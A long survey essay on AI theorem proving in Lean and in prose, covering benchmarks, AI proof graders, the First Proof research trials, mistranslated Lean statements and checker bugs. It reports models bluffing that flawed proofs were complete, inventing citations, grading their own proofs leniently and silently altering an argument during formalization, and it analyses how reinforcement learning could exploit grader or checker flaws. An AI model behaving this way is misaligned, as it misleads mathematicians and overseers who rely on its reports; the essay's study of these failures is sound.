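Later results suggest that general-purpose models can now solve contest problems without specialized systems. NEAR AI lists the general-purpose model DeepSeek V4 as the basis of its entry, one of five systems with a full score on PutnamBench. On research mathematics, however, Claude Code did far better in *AIProver* when a specialized system assisted it. Specialized systems therefore still have some use on harder material, and elsewhere their main advantage is price.

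### What each explanation can claim

The speed of provers' recent progress supports the verifiability explanation. The best public result on PutnamBench rose from about half the problems in July 2025 to 99% in January 2026, and provers learned largely from proofs that AI models had written and Lean had accepted. During Seed-Prover 1.5's RL, its success rate on its training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and its score on a sample of PutnamBench rose too. The model also looked things up in Mathlib less often as training went on. ByteDance thinks it was learning the library through practice, which would mean that RL can partly replace learning from existing Lean code.

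The early failures on harder algebra did not last either. The best model in the original *FATE* paper proved 3% of the graduate-level problems in Lean. Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 80% a month later, and Leanstral 1.5 proved 87%. These results are good evidence that formal provers can become strong without people writing much more Lean, at least in mathematics up to this level.

Supporters of the data-abundance explanation can answer that much of the mathematics came from prose. Their best evidence is *Hilbert*, in which a better general-purpose model made far more difference than anything on the Lean side. They can also point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro could already solve about 83% of PutnamBench problems in natural language by mid-2025, while Lean systems took until December to match that, using ten H20-days of computing per problem. By then, according to ByteDance, DeepSeek's natural-language model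 had a nearly perfect score on the 2024 Putnam. Lean systems may have improved faster in late 2025 partly because they started from behind, while natural-language systems had little room left to improve on these problems.

NanoProof, by Kripner and Straka, gives a rough idea of what a prover can do without a large pretrained model. It proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts per problem. The 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2, which builds on a large pretrained model, proved 84.6% with 32 attempts per problem, according to *Gödel's Poetry* (2025). But NanoProof also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that AlphaProof did, so we can't attribute the whole difference to pretraining text.

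Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. The checker made up for the shortage of Lean proofs but did much less to supply mathematical ideas, which came largely from models trained on prose.

The shortage of definitions remains. On the hardest *FATE* problems, Seed-Prover 1.5 scored 33% in December 2025 and Leanstral 1.5 scored 34% seven months later. ByteDance blames the difficulty of the problems and gaps in Mathlib. Leanstral is a much cheaper system, so its score doesn't prove that progress has stopped. But we should expect Lean's checker to help least on these problems, and research mathematics is more like them than like the Putnam. Putnam problems are meant to be solvable without research papers, while a prover working on a research problem may need results from dozens of papers, which a person or model must first put into Lean.

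## How well natural-language proofs can be graded

Provers get many of their ideas from models that reason in prose, so progress in Lean depends partly on progress in prose reasoning. Prose proofs have no kernel to check them, so they need a grader, and how accurate it must be depends on what the grades are for. RL can tolerate a fair number of random grading mistakes, but a mathematician who wants to build on a theorem needs the proof of that theorem to be right.

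One false step can invalidate a proof, which makes long proofs hard to grade as well as hard to write. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step proof in which each step is right 99.9% of the time, about 87% of the flawed proofs would contain just one or two false steps, which the grader has to find among nearly a thousand sound ones. The grader also has to avoid objecting to sound steps. If it wrongly objected to one sound step in 1,000, it would reject about 63% of the correct proofs.

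Prose proofs also omit steps. The phrase "by a standard argument" may replace a page of routine work or hide a gap, and often only someone who knows the field can tell which.

### Olympiad proofs in early 2025

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of the problems' release. The contest has six proof problems worth seven points each, and every model tried each problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them graded each problem, using marking schemes that the researchers wrote because the contest doesn't publish any.

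The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, averaging 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 proofs earned full marks. Such models were already doing about as well as top students in contests with numerical answers.

Faulty logic was the most common error. Models also called crucial steps trivial, assumed that a pattern in small cases always held, and often repeated the same wrong approach in all four attempts. Gemini cited results that don't exist. Some of the odder errors seem to come from earlier training on final answers, which taught models to put an answer in a box. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions, then boxed 2 as its answer.

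Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always presented their proofs as complete, apart from two attempts by o3.

Petrov and colleagues then tried to replace the judges with AI models, giving each one the marking scheme and a correct solution. Averaging their results over the 11 models gives these scores:

| Grader | Average score out of 42 |
|---|---|
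| Human judges | 4.6 |
| o4-mini | 9.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 17.5 |
| o3-mini | 18.7 |

On average, the human judges withheld 37.4 points and o3-mini gave 14.1 points more than they did, so it must have awarded at least 38% of the points they withheld. Of the three AI graders' 33 total scores, 32 were higher than the judges'. The most accurate grader, o4-mini, favoured OpenAI's models and gave its highest score to its own proofs. A developer who used o3-mini's grades as a reward would have trained a model largely to write proofs that o3-mini overrates.

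Scores on the same problems rose quickly. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts grade newer systems that summer. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy scored 76% on the USAMO problems, and the version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal level at the IMO scored 69%. But on 18 new problems written by IMO medallists, Deep Think scored 61% and Grok only 11%. Much of Grok's apparent progress may therefore have come from overfitting to public problems.

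### How DeepSeek trained a grader

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a better grader and used it to train a model that writes proofs in prose. They started with 17,503 contest problems from Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs for them. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error. The grader learned through reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and score it without a reference solution. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.

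Under this reward, the grader could give a bad proof the right score for an invented reason and still earn the full reward. The team therefore had experts rate the grader's criticisms on whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. When the team multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores remained as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also supplied the ratings in that comparison, so they are not independent evidence that the criticisms improved.

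Next came the proof-writing model. Asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, a model tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore required the model to follow every proof with a criticism of it, and set its reward to

```
0.76 × (score of the proof)
  + 0.24 × (accuracy of the model's own score) × (quality of its criticism)
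```

If the criticism gets full marks for quality, the formula gives these rewards:

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that has written a worthless proof scores higher for reporting that the proof fails than for claiming it is correct. But a good proof still scores much higher than an accurate report on a bad one, so the model has an incentive to fix the faults it finds before it finishes.

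As the proofs improved, their faults became harder to spot, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. The team had the grader analyse each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and according to DeepSeek its results agreed well with experts' judgments.

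For each contest problem, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It also solved four problems from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Mathematical experts marked the proofs for the paper, so these are not official contest scores.

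DeepSeek also reported that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems. That result deserves less weight, because DeepSeek's grader marked the proofs and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to score well on that grader.

Demanding 64 favourable analyses is a powerful test if the grader's mistakes are independent. If a single analysis detected a certain fault only 10% of the time, all 64 would miss it about 0.1% of the time. The main drawback is false alarms. If each analysis wrongly reported a fault in a correct proof 5% of the time, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass all 64, while a false-alarm rate of 1% would let about half of them through. This is why it was worth training a model to catch faults that the grader invents. However, more analyses will not help if a systematic error makes the grader miss the same fault every time.

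DeepSeek's contest-level result counts against the simplest version of the verifiability explanation, which predicts that prose proofs will lag behind formal ones because prose is hard to check. The team made prose proofs easier to check by using expert scores and a model already trained on a large amount of human text. Wei's version of the explanation can account for this, because he allows that preparation can make a task easier to verify. But here the preparation depended on abundant text.

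### How often AI graders agree with experts

Luong and colleagues measured AI grading in two ways and got very different results. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 840 olympiad proofs by 14 public models, using a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Its average scores for the models correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones, where 1 is perfect. For 170 of Google's internal systems on the harder problems, the correlation was 0.87.

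In the other test, models graded 1,000 proofs as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect, without a reference solution or guidelines. There were roughly equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54% of the time.

Part of the difference comes from the missing reference solutions, and part from averaging. If a grader is typically off by two points on a single proof, and its errors are random, its average over 30 problems will be off by only about 0.4 points. Consistent leniency doesn't lower a correlation either, so a grader that gave every model three points too many would still correlate perfectly with the experts. High correlations therefore show that AI graders can rank models, which is useful to developers, but they are weak evidence that the grade on a particular proof is right.

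Deep Think was much better than o3 at writing olympiad proofs, but it put only 50% of the 1,000 proofs in the right category. When Luong and colleagues converted the categories into points, Deep Think's average error was about 1.3 points out of 7, slightly lower than o3's. This fits Albert Jiang's suspicion that checking a proof may be no easier for an AI model than writing one.

Luong and colleagues found that Gemini, when grading proofs, sometimes missed errors in the overall logic and sometimes marked down correct proofs for taking an unusual approach. It most often confused incorrect proofs with partly correct ones, which matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a proof is right. Grading final answers was much easier. With an answer key, Gemini accepted 0.4% of the wrong answers and rejected 1.5% of the right ones.

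Models seem able to learn grading from fairly few examples. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on their collection of about 5,000 judged proofs. The model then matched Gemini 2.5 Pro at deciding whether a proof was correct and came close to GPT-5, the best model they tested. For newer graders, *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) publishes the human verdict on each entry alongside verdicts from Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, so readers can work out how often each model was too lenient or too harsh.

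AI graders appear to become more lenient as problems get harder. At the 2026 IMO, the two failed proofs that NVIDIA's AI graders overrated were for problems 3 and 6, usually the hardest in the contest. Moshkov and colleagues report that a separate jury of AI models also overrated both proofs. Six problems is a very small sample, but the pattern is worrying because false acceptances do the most damage on problems where correct attempts are rarest.

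### Research problems in the First Proof trials

Olympiad problems have known solutions and a familiar style. The First Proof project instead tests AI on lemmas from current research that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten such questions in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted for a short time.

That first batch had no formal grading, and it was hard to tell how well anyone had done. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and that two of the proofs were correct. OpenAI entered an unreleased model and said in one statement that at least five of its proofs were likely correct, and in another that at least six were. Mathematicians found possible gaps in at least one of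 the six. OpenAI also acknowledged that people had picked the best of a few attempts at some problems.

The second batch was much stricter (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The contributors had a proof of at most eight pages for each of ten new problems. They first tried the problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit, and kept only those the models failed to solve. The organizers then ran four AI systems themselves, giving each 24 hours and no human help. Three were harnesses, programs built by academic teams that call public models many times, and the fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt.

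The systems produced 39 proofs. Two or three referees rated each one, without knowing which system had written it, as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

| System | Proofs that passed | Essentially flawless | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | 1 | $4,799 |
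| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | 2 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | 0 | $1,014 |

Server errors at OpenAI ruined ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 6, which both of the other systems based on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved. This is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with six or seven problems. Together, the four systems produced passing proofs for seven problems. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5, on randomly driven heat flow, took a different approach from the contributors' proof and established a stronger intermediate result. None of the systems made much progress on problem 4, which was in geometry.

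Grading the proofs took far more human effort than writing them. Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days in June, and the whole process took five days. If every referee worked both days, each proof took about a day and a half of expert time to grade, whereas ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote each of its proofs for about $12.

Most disagreements between referees were about how serious a fault was, rather than whether there was one. On ProofCouncil's proof for problem 1, one referee wanted minor revisions for unclear wording and the other called it essentially flawless. The proof for problem 8 was harder to judge. It relied on a claim that it presented as a published fact, but neither source it cited established the claim. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it, then debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected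 the proof.

The organizers separated minor revisions from major ones by asking referees whether they would trust another expert to fix the error without checking the correction. The rule is sensible, but it makes the grade depend on the referee's confidence as well as on the proof. Lean, by contrast, would have rejected the proof for problem 8 until someone supplied the missing argument.

In October, the organizers released results for a third batch of ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports nine correct proofs for ProofCouncil, seven for GPT-6 Astra, four for MerLean, three for Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, and none for Humanize, which uses open-weight models. The problems were new, so the rise in ProofCouncil's score from six to nine is only a rough measure of progress. According to *From Solvers to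 Research* (2026), only four of ProofCouncil's proofs got full marks for how they were written. Repeated revision had also replaced a better argument with a worse one.

### Persuasive false proofs

Kevin Buzzard worries that AI systems will write false proofs persuasive enough to mislead readers. The second batch of First Proof contains some good examples. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The model easily deduced the result from this theorem, which was essentially the statement it had to prove. All three referees noticed, but they were experts in the field, and a less specialized reader might have missed it.

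Its proof for problem 5 contained a subtler error. It cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning that there may be exceptions, but they have probability zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. They also report that AI proofs often covered routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. A reader who checks a few steps at random will probably pick sound ones and trust the proof more as a result.

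Training could make this worse, because RL favours any kind of error the grader consistently misses. DeepSeek's meta-verifier does not solve this problem, because it looks for faults the grader invented, not ones the grader missed.

Some evidence also suggests that systems have become more honest about their failures. The models in *Proof or Bluff?* almost never admitted that they had failed to solve a problem. In First Proof's second batch, systems acknowledged that at least four of their 22 failed proofs were incomplete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed that its false proof for problem 5 was complete, but it had been prompted not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have encouraged bluffing. In the third batch, Siege declined to submit anything for five problems and got three of the other five right. Scores ran from −1 to 1 and a missing proof scored 0, so a system could presumably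 gain by withholding a proof it expected to be wrong.

AI grading now seems good enough to use in training at olympiad level. DeepSeek's results are the best evidence for this, because experts marked the proofs in the end. But most of the evidence that graders have improved comes from contests, while Buzzard's worry matters most in research, where proofs are longer, correct attempts are rarer, and there is often no reference solution. NVIDIA's two failed proofs suggest that AI approval is unreliable even on the hardest olympiad problems.

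OpenAI's October 2026 release shows how much work this leaves for people. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that about half of the 722 manuscripts were unverified at release. OpenAI soon withdrew three, and the blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that all three came from the group without Lean proofs. That number is low, but it covers only the errors found so far. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per proof, grading the roughly 360 unverified manuscripts would take about 540 days of expert time. Many are probably harder to check than the AI proofs of First Proof's lemmas, which were limited to 12 pages.

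## What a Lean check guarantees and what it leaves open

Lean can establish that the steps of a formal proof follow from the axioms, but not that the Lean statement expresses what the mathematician meant (statement fidelity), or that the Lean proof is the same argument as the one in the accompanying paper. So a Lean proof doesn't rule out every problem with a paper, even though none of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew had one.

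Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out the tests that AI-generated Lean code should pass. Buzzard had no reason to think that OpenAI's code would fail them, but in mid-November many of the papers had not yet been tested this way.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (2026) contain a deliberately bad translation of the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Here it is with a different proof:

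```
theorem odd_of_prime (p : ℕ) (p_prime : Nat.Prime p)
    (p_four : p = 4) : Odd p := by
  rw [p_four] at p_prime
  exact absurd p_prime (by norm_num)
```

The translation should assume that p is greater than 2, but it assumes that p equals 4. This contradicts the assumption that p is prime, and anything follows from a contradiction. The `rw` line replaces p with 4 in that assumption. In the last line, `norm_num` shows that 4 isn't prime, and `absurd` uses the contradiction to finish the proof. The same two lines would prove that p is even. Lean accepts the theorem because it is true, even though no number satisfies its assumptions.

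Division by zero can cause a less obvious mistake. On paper, no real number has a reciprocal of 0, yet Lean accepts this proof that one does:

```
theorem zero_reciprocal : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Functions in Mathlib have to return a value for every input, so by convention x / 0 and the logarithm of 0 are both 0. This is harmless as long as whoever writes the statement adds the assumption that the denominator or the logarithm's argument isn't zero.

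*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example that is easier to miss. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But the Mathlib function that finds the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A model can therefore translate the definition using this function, and Lean will accept proofs about n even though no number fits the textbook's definition.

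Lean can't catch these mistakes because its kernel works only from the definitions in the code. It can't compare the code with the intended meaning, which is in an English sentence or a mathematician's head.

Some mistranslations come to light when nobody can prove the result. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, and therefore unprovable, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A proof attempt can expose a mistake that makes a statement false, but not one that makes it empty or too weak. A model under pressure to get a proof accepted is more likely to produce an empty or weak statement, because those are easy to prove.

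### How often translations go wrong

The error rate depends heavily on the material. In 2024, DeepMind's translator for AlphaProof mistranslated 40% of a test set of olympiad problems, which were short enough for people to compare each translation with the original. Whole textbooks seem much harder. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 of them, producing about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who looked at the results. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find any formalized statement in it without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the proved parts of an algebraic geometry book were exactly the parts already in Mathlib.

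These were spot checks by critics, so they don't give an error rate for the whole collection. They show that a collection can have a high rate of accepted code and still contain very poor translations. Meta had also checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI models.

OpenAI's release has a milder problem, which is that some of its Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, slightly fewer than The Indian Express did, and finds this problem in about 38 of them, or 13%. That leaves only about 35% of the 722 papers with Lean code that states the main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published some formalizations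 before they were finished.

The usual answer to worries about fidelity is that people only need to check the statement. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, points out that Fermat's Last Theorem has a long proof but a short statement, so a person can check the statement and leave the proof to Lean. This works well for Fermat because the statement needs little more than whole numbers and powers.

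Checking what a Lean statement means is harder when the definitions are long. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

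He thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This is less circular than it sounds, because if the code defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a proof would not rule out a definition that is too broad. If the list accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be easy to prove and worthless.

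### When the Lean proof is not the proof in the paper

A valid Lean proof of a correct statement does not show that the proof in the paper is right. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the corrected proof.

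The team, led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, then examined OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI had published Lean code and a paper claiming that solutions can break down in finite time. The team found places where the code and the paper prove different things.

One of them is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. Given a smooth function F, the lemma concerns another function, written N⁻¹F, whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. The paper and the code both limit how large the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F can be, but they need different information about F:

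```
Paper:   ‖N⁻¹F‖ (m derivatives)  ≤  C · ‖F‖ (m + 4 derivatives)
Lean:    ‖N⁻¹F‖ (m derivatives)  ≤  K · ‖F‖ (m + 5 derivatives)
```

Both proofs break the function into waves and add up their contributions. In the paper, the contribution of a wave with frequency k shrinks like 1/(1 + |k|)³. In the Lean proof, it shrinks roughly like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, but this requires one more derivative of F. The frequencies are two-dimensional, so any power above 2 gives a finite total and both methods work. However, the Lean code proves a weaker estimate than the paper claims.

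The other main example is a bound involving pressure, from the part of the paper that shows two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The Lean proof splits the integral differently and uses different inequalities, so the two bounds are hard to compare.

Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks that the Lean code contains a solution to the problem and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only one of them, and the one in the paper still needs human referees. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere can't cite the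 Lean code as evidence for the four-derivative version.

Mismatches like these are to be expected, because a model translating a proof revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards staying close to the paper. If the paper contains an error, the model has to depart from the paper to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem of deciding whether a program will ever stop. They reason that a text may define a number that exists only if some equation has no solution, and no program can determine this for every equation. This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text. It has little bearing on ordinary papers, whose authors normally show that the objects they define exist. Human translators produced Mathlib despite facing the same limit.

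Authors can also simply report where the Lean proof differs from the written one. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026) lists such differences and states that Lean has verified its three main theorems but not every estimate or constant in the text. The formalization still exposed errors and missing conditions in the written version, which the paper then corrected.

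### Bugs in the checker

Lean is usually right about whether a proof is valid, but like all software it has bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a tiny false proof that Lean 4.33.1 appeared to accept. Lean can evaluate a function from its logical definition or by running compiled code, which is faster. For one operation on text strings, the logical definition gave an empty string and the compiled code gave a non-empty one. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it could prove anything.

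This bug was outside the kernel. The false proof needed a tactic called `native_decide`, which trusts compiled code, and Lean records that trust as an extra axiom. The command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on, immediately exposed it. Lean's developers merged a partial fix about three hours after the report and fixed the rest within five days. However, Trail of Bits found the bug while experimenting with GPT-5.6, and a model that can help find such a bug could presumably also find one while trying to earn a reward.

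The kernel has also had at least one soundness bug, meaning a bug that can let it accept a proof of something false. The list of axioms doesn't protect against this, because the fault is in the kernel itself. The main defence is to run the proof through other kernels written by different people. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions exist in several programming languages and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. If a false proof had a 1% chance of getting past each of three checkers, and their bugs were independent, it would have a one in a million chance of getting past all three.

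The checkers' bugs may not be entirely independent. The checkers all implement the same logic, so a flaw in that logic would affect them all. They may also trust the same information in the file they read. For this reason, kiota, a newer checker on Lean's *Checker "kiota"* page, recomputes some of that information. Kiota checked all of Mathlib in 37 minutes, but it didn't finish checking OpenAI's Navier–Stokes and Euler code. An unfinished check doesn't show that the code has an error, but it doesn't add confidence in the code either.

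### How people checked the Riemann hypothesis proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, equals zero. The check that followed is probably the most careful so far. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks, which unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) summarizes.

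| What could have gone wrong | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and produced the same exported proof; Sutherland's log covers all 175,187 files |
| The statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| The code proves some other statement | Two separate tools compared the theorem with a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib |
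| The proof assumes something unproved | The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
| A checker has a bug | Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof |

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis, part of the authors' work on Mathlib, more than a year before Alpöge's proof. So neither he nor Claude had a chance to adjust the statement to fit the proof. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Sutherland also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements mathematically equivalent to the hypothesis. That is a good test of whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis, because a subtly wrong definition would probably break at least one of the equivalences.

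The tools compare the compiled theorems because code among the 17 million lines could change what familiar notation means, and someone comparing the statements by eye could miss that. In May 2025, Jason Rute had already proposed in the Lean community chat that Lean adopt an official tool for this, because the existing ones lacked official support and might depend on buggy components. One of those, SafeVerify, has checked some of the entries on PutnamBench's leaderboard, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index.

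The checkers also worked from an exported copy of the proof that contains no runnable code. A Lean file can run programs when someone compiles it, and could in theory interfere with the software that checks it. (Buzzard took a similar precaution with Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which he opened in a sandbox. His own computer ran out of memory, and he managed to compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.)

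Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. These proofs address the worry that every checker shares a flaw in Lean's logic. Con-leche accepted the exported proof in just over three minutes, and nanoda, a checker written in Rust, took about 28 minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, hit its computing limit on five of the files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

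Some checks were still unfinished when the communities declared their confidence. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that Sutherland's log listed several full rechecks as still running on November 22. Those rechecks are unlikely to change the result, since so many independent checks were already complete. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026).

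Alpöge published no conventional paper with the code, so nobody could compare the two. The problem Hansen's team found will arise when people write the proof up. Rubinstein has already released a draft explanation, and Lean's check of the code doesn't cover it. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand all of the arguments.

### Lean as a reward and as a certificate

These gaps matter little when Lean is used as a training reward. AlphaProof learned well despite training on many mistranslated problems. Empty statements waste some of a prover's practice and may teach it to look for contradictions in its assumptions, but they are fairly easy to remove, since a prover can try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. It doesn't matter during training whether the Lean proof matches a paper.

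The serious risks to training come from errors that a model can learn to exploit. If a prover found a way to make Lean accept any statement, every attempt that used it would be rewarded, and RL would quickly make the prover rely on it. Developers can guard against this by allowing only the standard axioms and by mixing in statements they know to be false, since a proof of one would reveal the bug. Similarly, if the model that translates problems were rewarded whenever Lean accepted a proof, it would learn to write statements that are easy to prove. Its translations need another test of fidelity to the original problems, and that test will usually be as fallible as the graders of natural-language proofs.

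A Lean certificate must prove one particular theorem, so a single wrong definition can make it worthless. This risk is now very small for the Riemann hypothesis but larger for the classification of finite simple groups, where nobody is known to have checked the definitions. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code seems to be good evidence that the theorem is true but is not much evidence that the paper is correct.

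This complicates the verifiability explanation a little. A developer can train a prover with only the kernel, which is very nearly perfect and takes little compute to run. But a mathematician who wants to trust a result also needs definitions that people have written and vetted, and Mathlib has those for only part of mathematics. So outside training, the advantage of formal proof also depends on careful human work. AI models can add definitions, but they can't yet be relied on to vet them.

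## Which route led in research mathematics in 2026

In most of the major AI results of 2026, a model worked out a proof in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean version followed. The Lean version can show that the result is true, but it played no part in finding the proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify because Levent Alpöge released it only as Lean code and has not shown how he and Claude worked from day to day.

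### From unit distances to Navier–Stokes

Paul Erdős conjectured that, for n points on a plane, the highest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. More precisely, for any fixed δ above zero, that number is eventually smaller than n^(1 + δ). On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. According to Understanding AI, this was the first time a language model had settled a fairly well-known open problem.

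The model found its counterexample in natural language, and another AI system translated the proof into Lean within about a week. The counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements. A computer could not confirm it by counting the distances in finitely many of them, because the claim it refutes is about all large n. The model needed a general argument, which no kernel could check until it was in Lean. This favours the data-abundance explanation, although RL on problems with checkable answers may well have taught the model some of the skill.

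Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus took the opposite route. Like the original AlphaProof, it looks for proofs in Lean, but it works on open problems, including questions posed by Erdős and conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where contributors often note unproved patterns. Because Lean's kernel checks the proofs, a system can try a long list of obscure conjectures unattended, and people need to look only at the ones it proves. First Proof's referees, by comparison, spent about a day and a half on each prose proof, and more than half of the proofs failed. But none of the year's most famous results is known to have come from a search in Lean.

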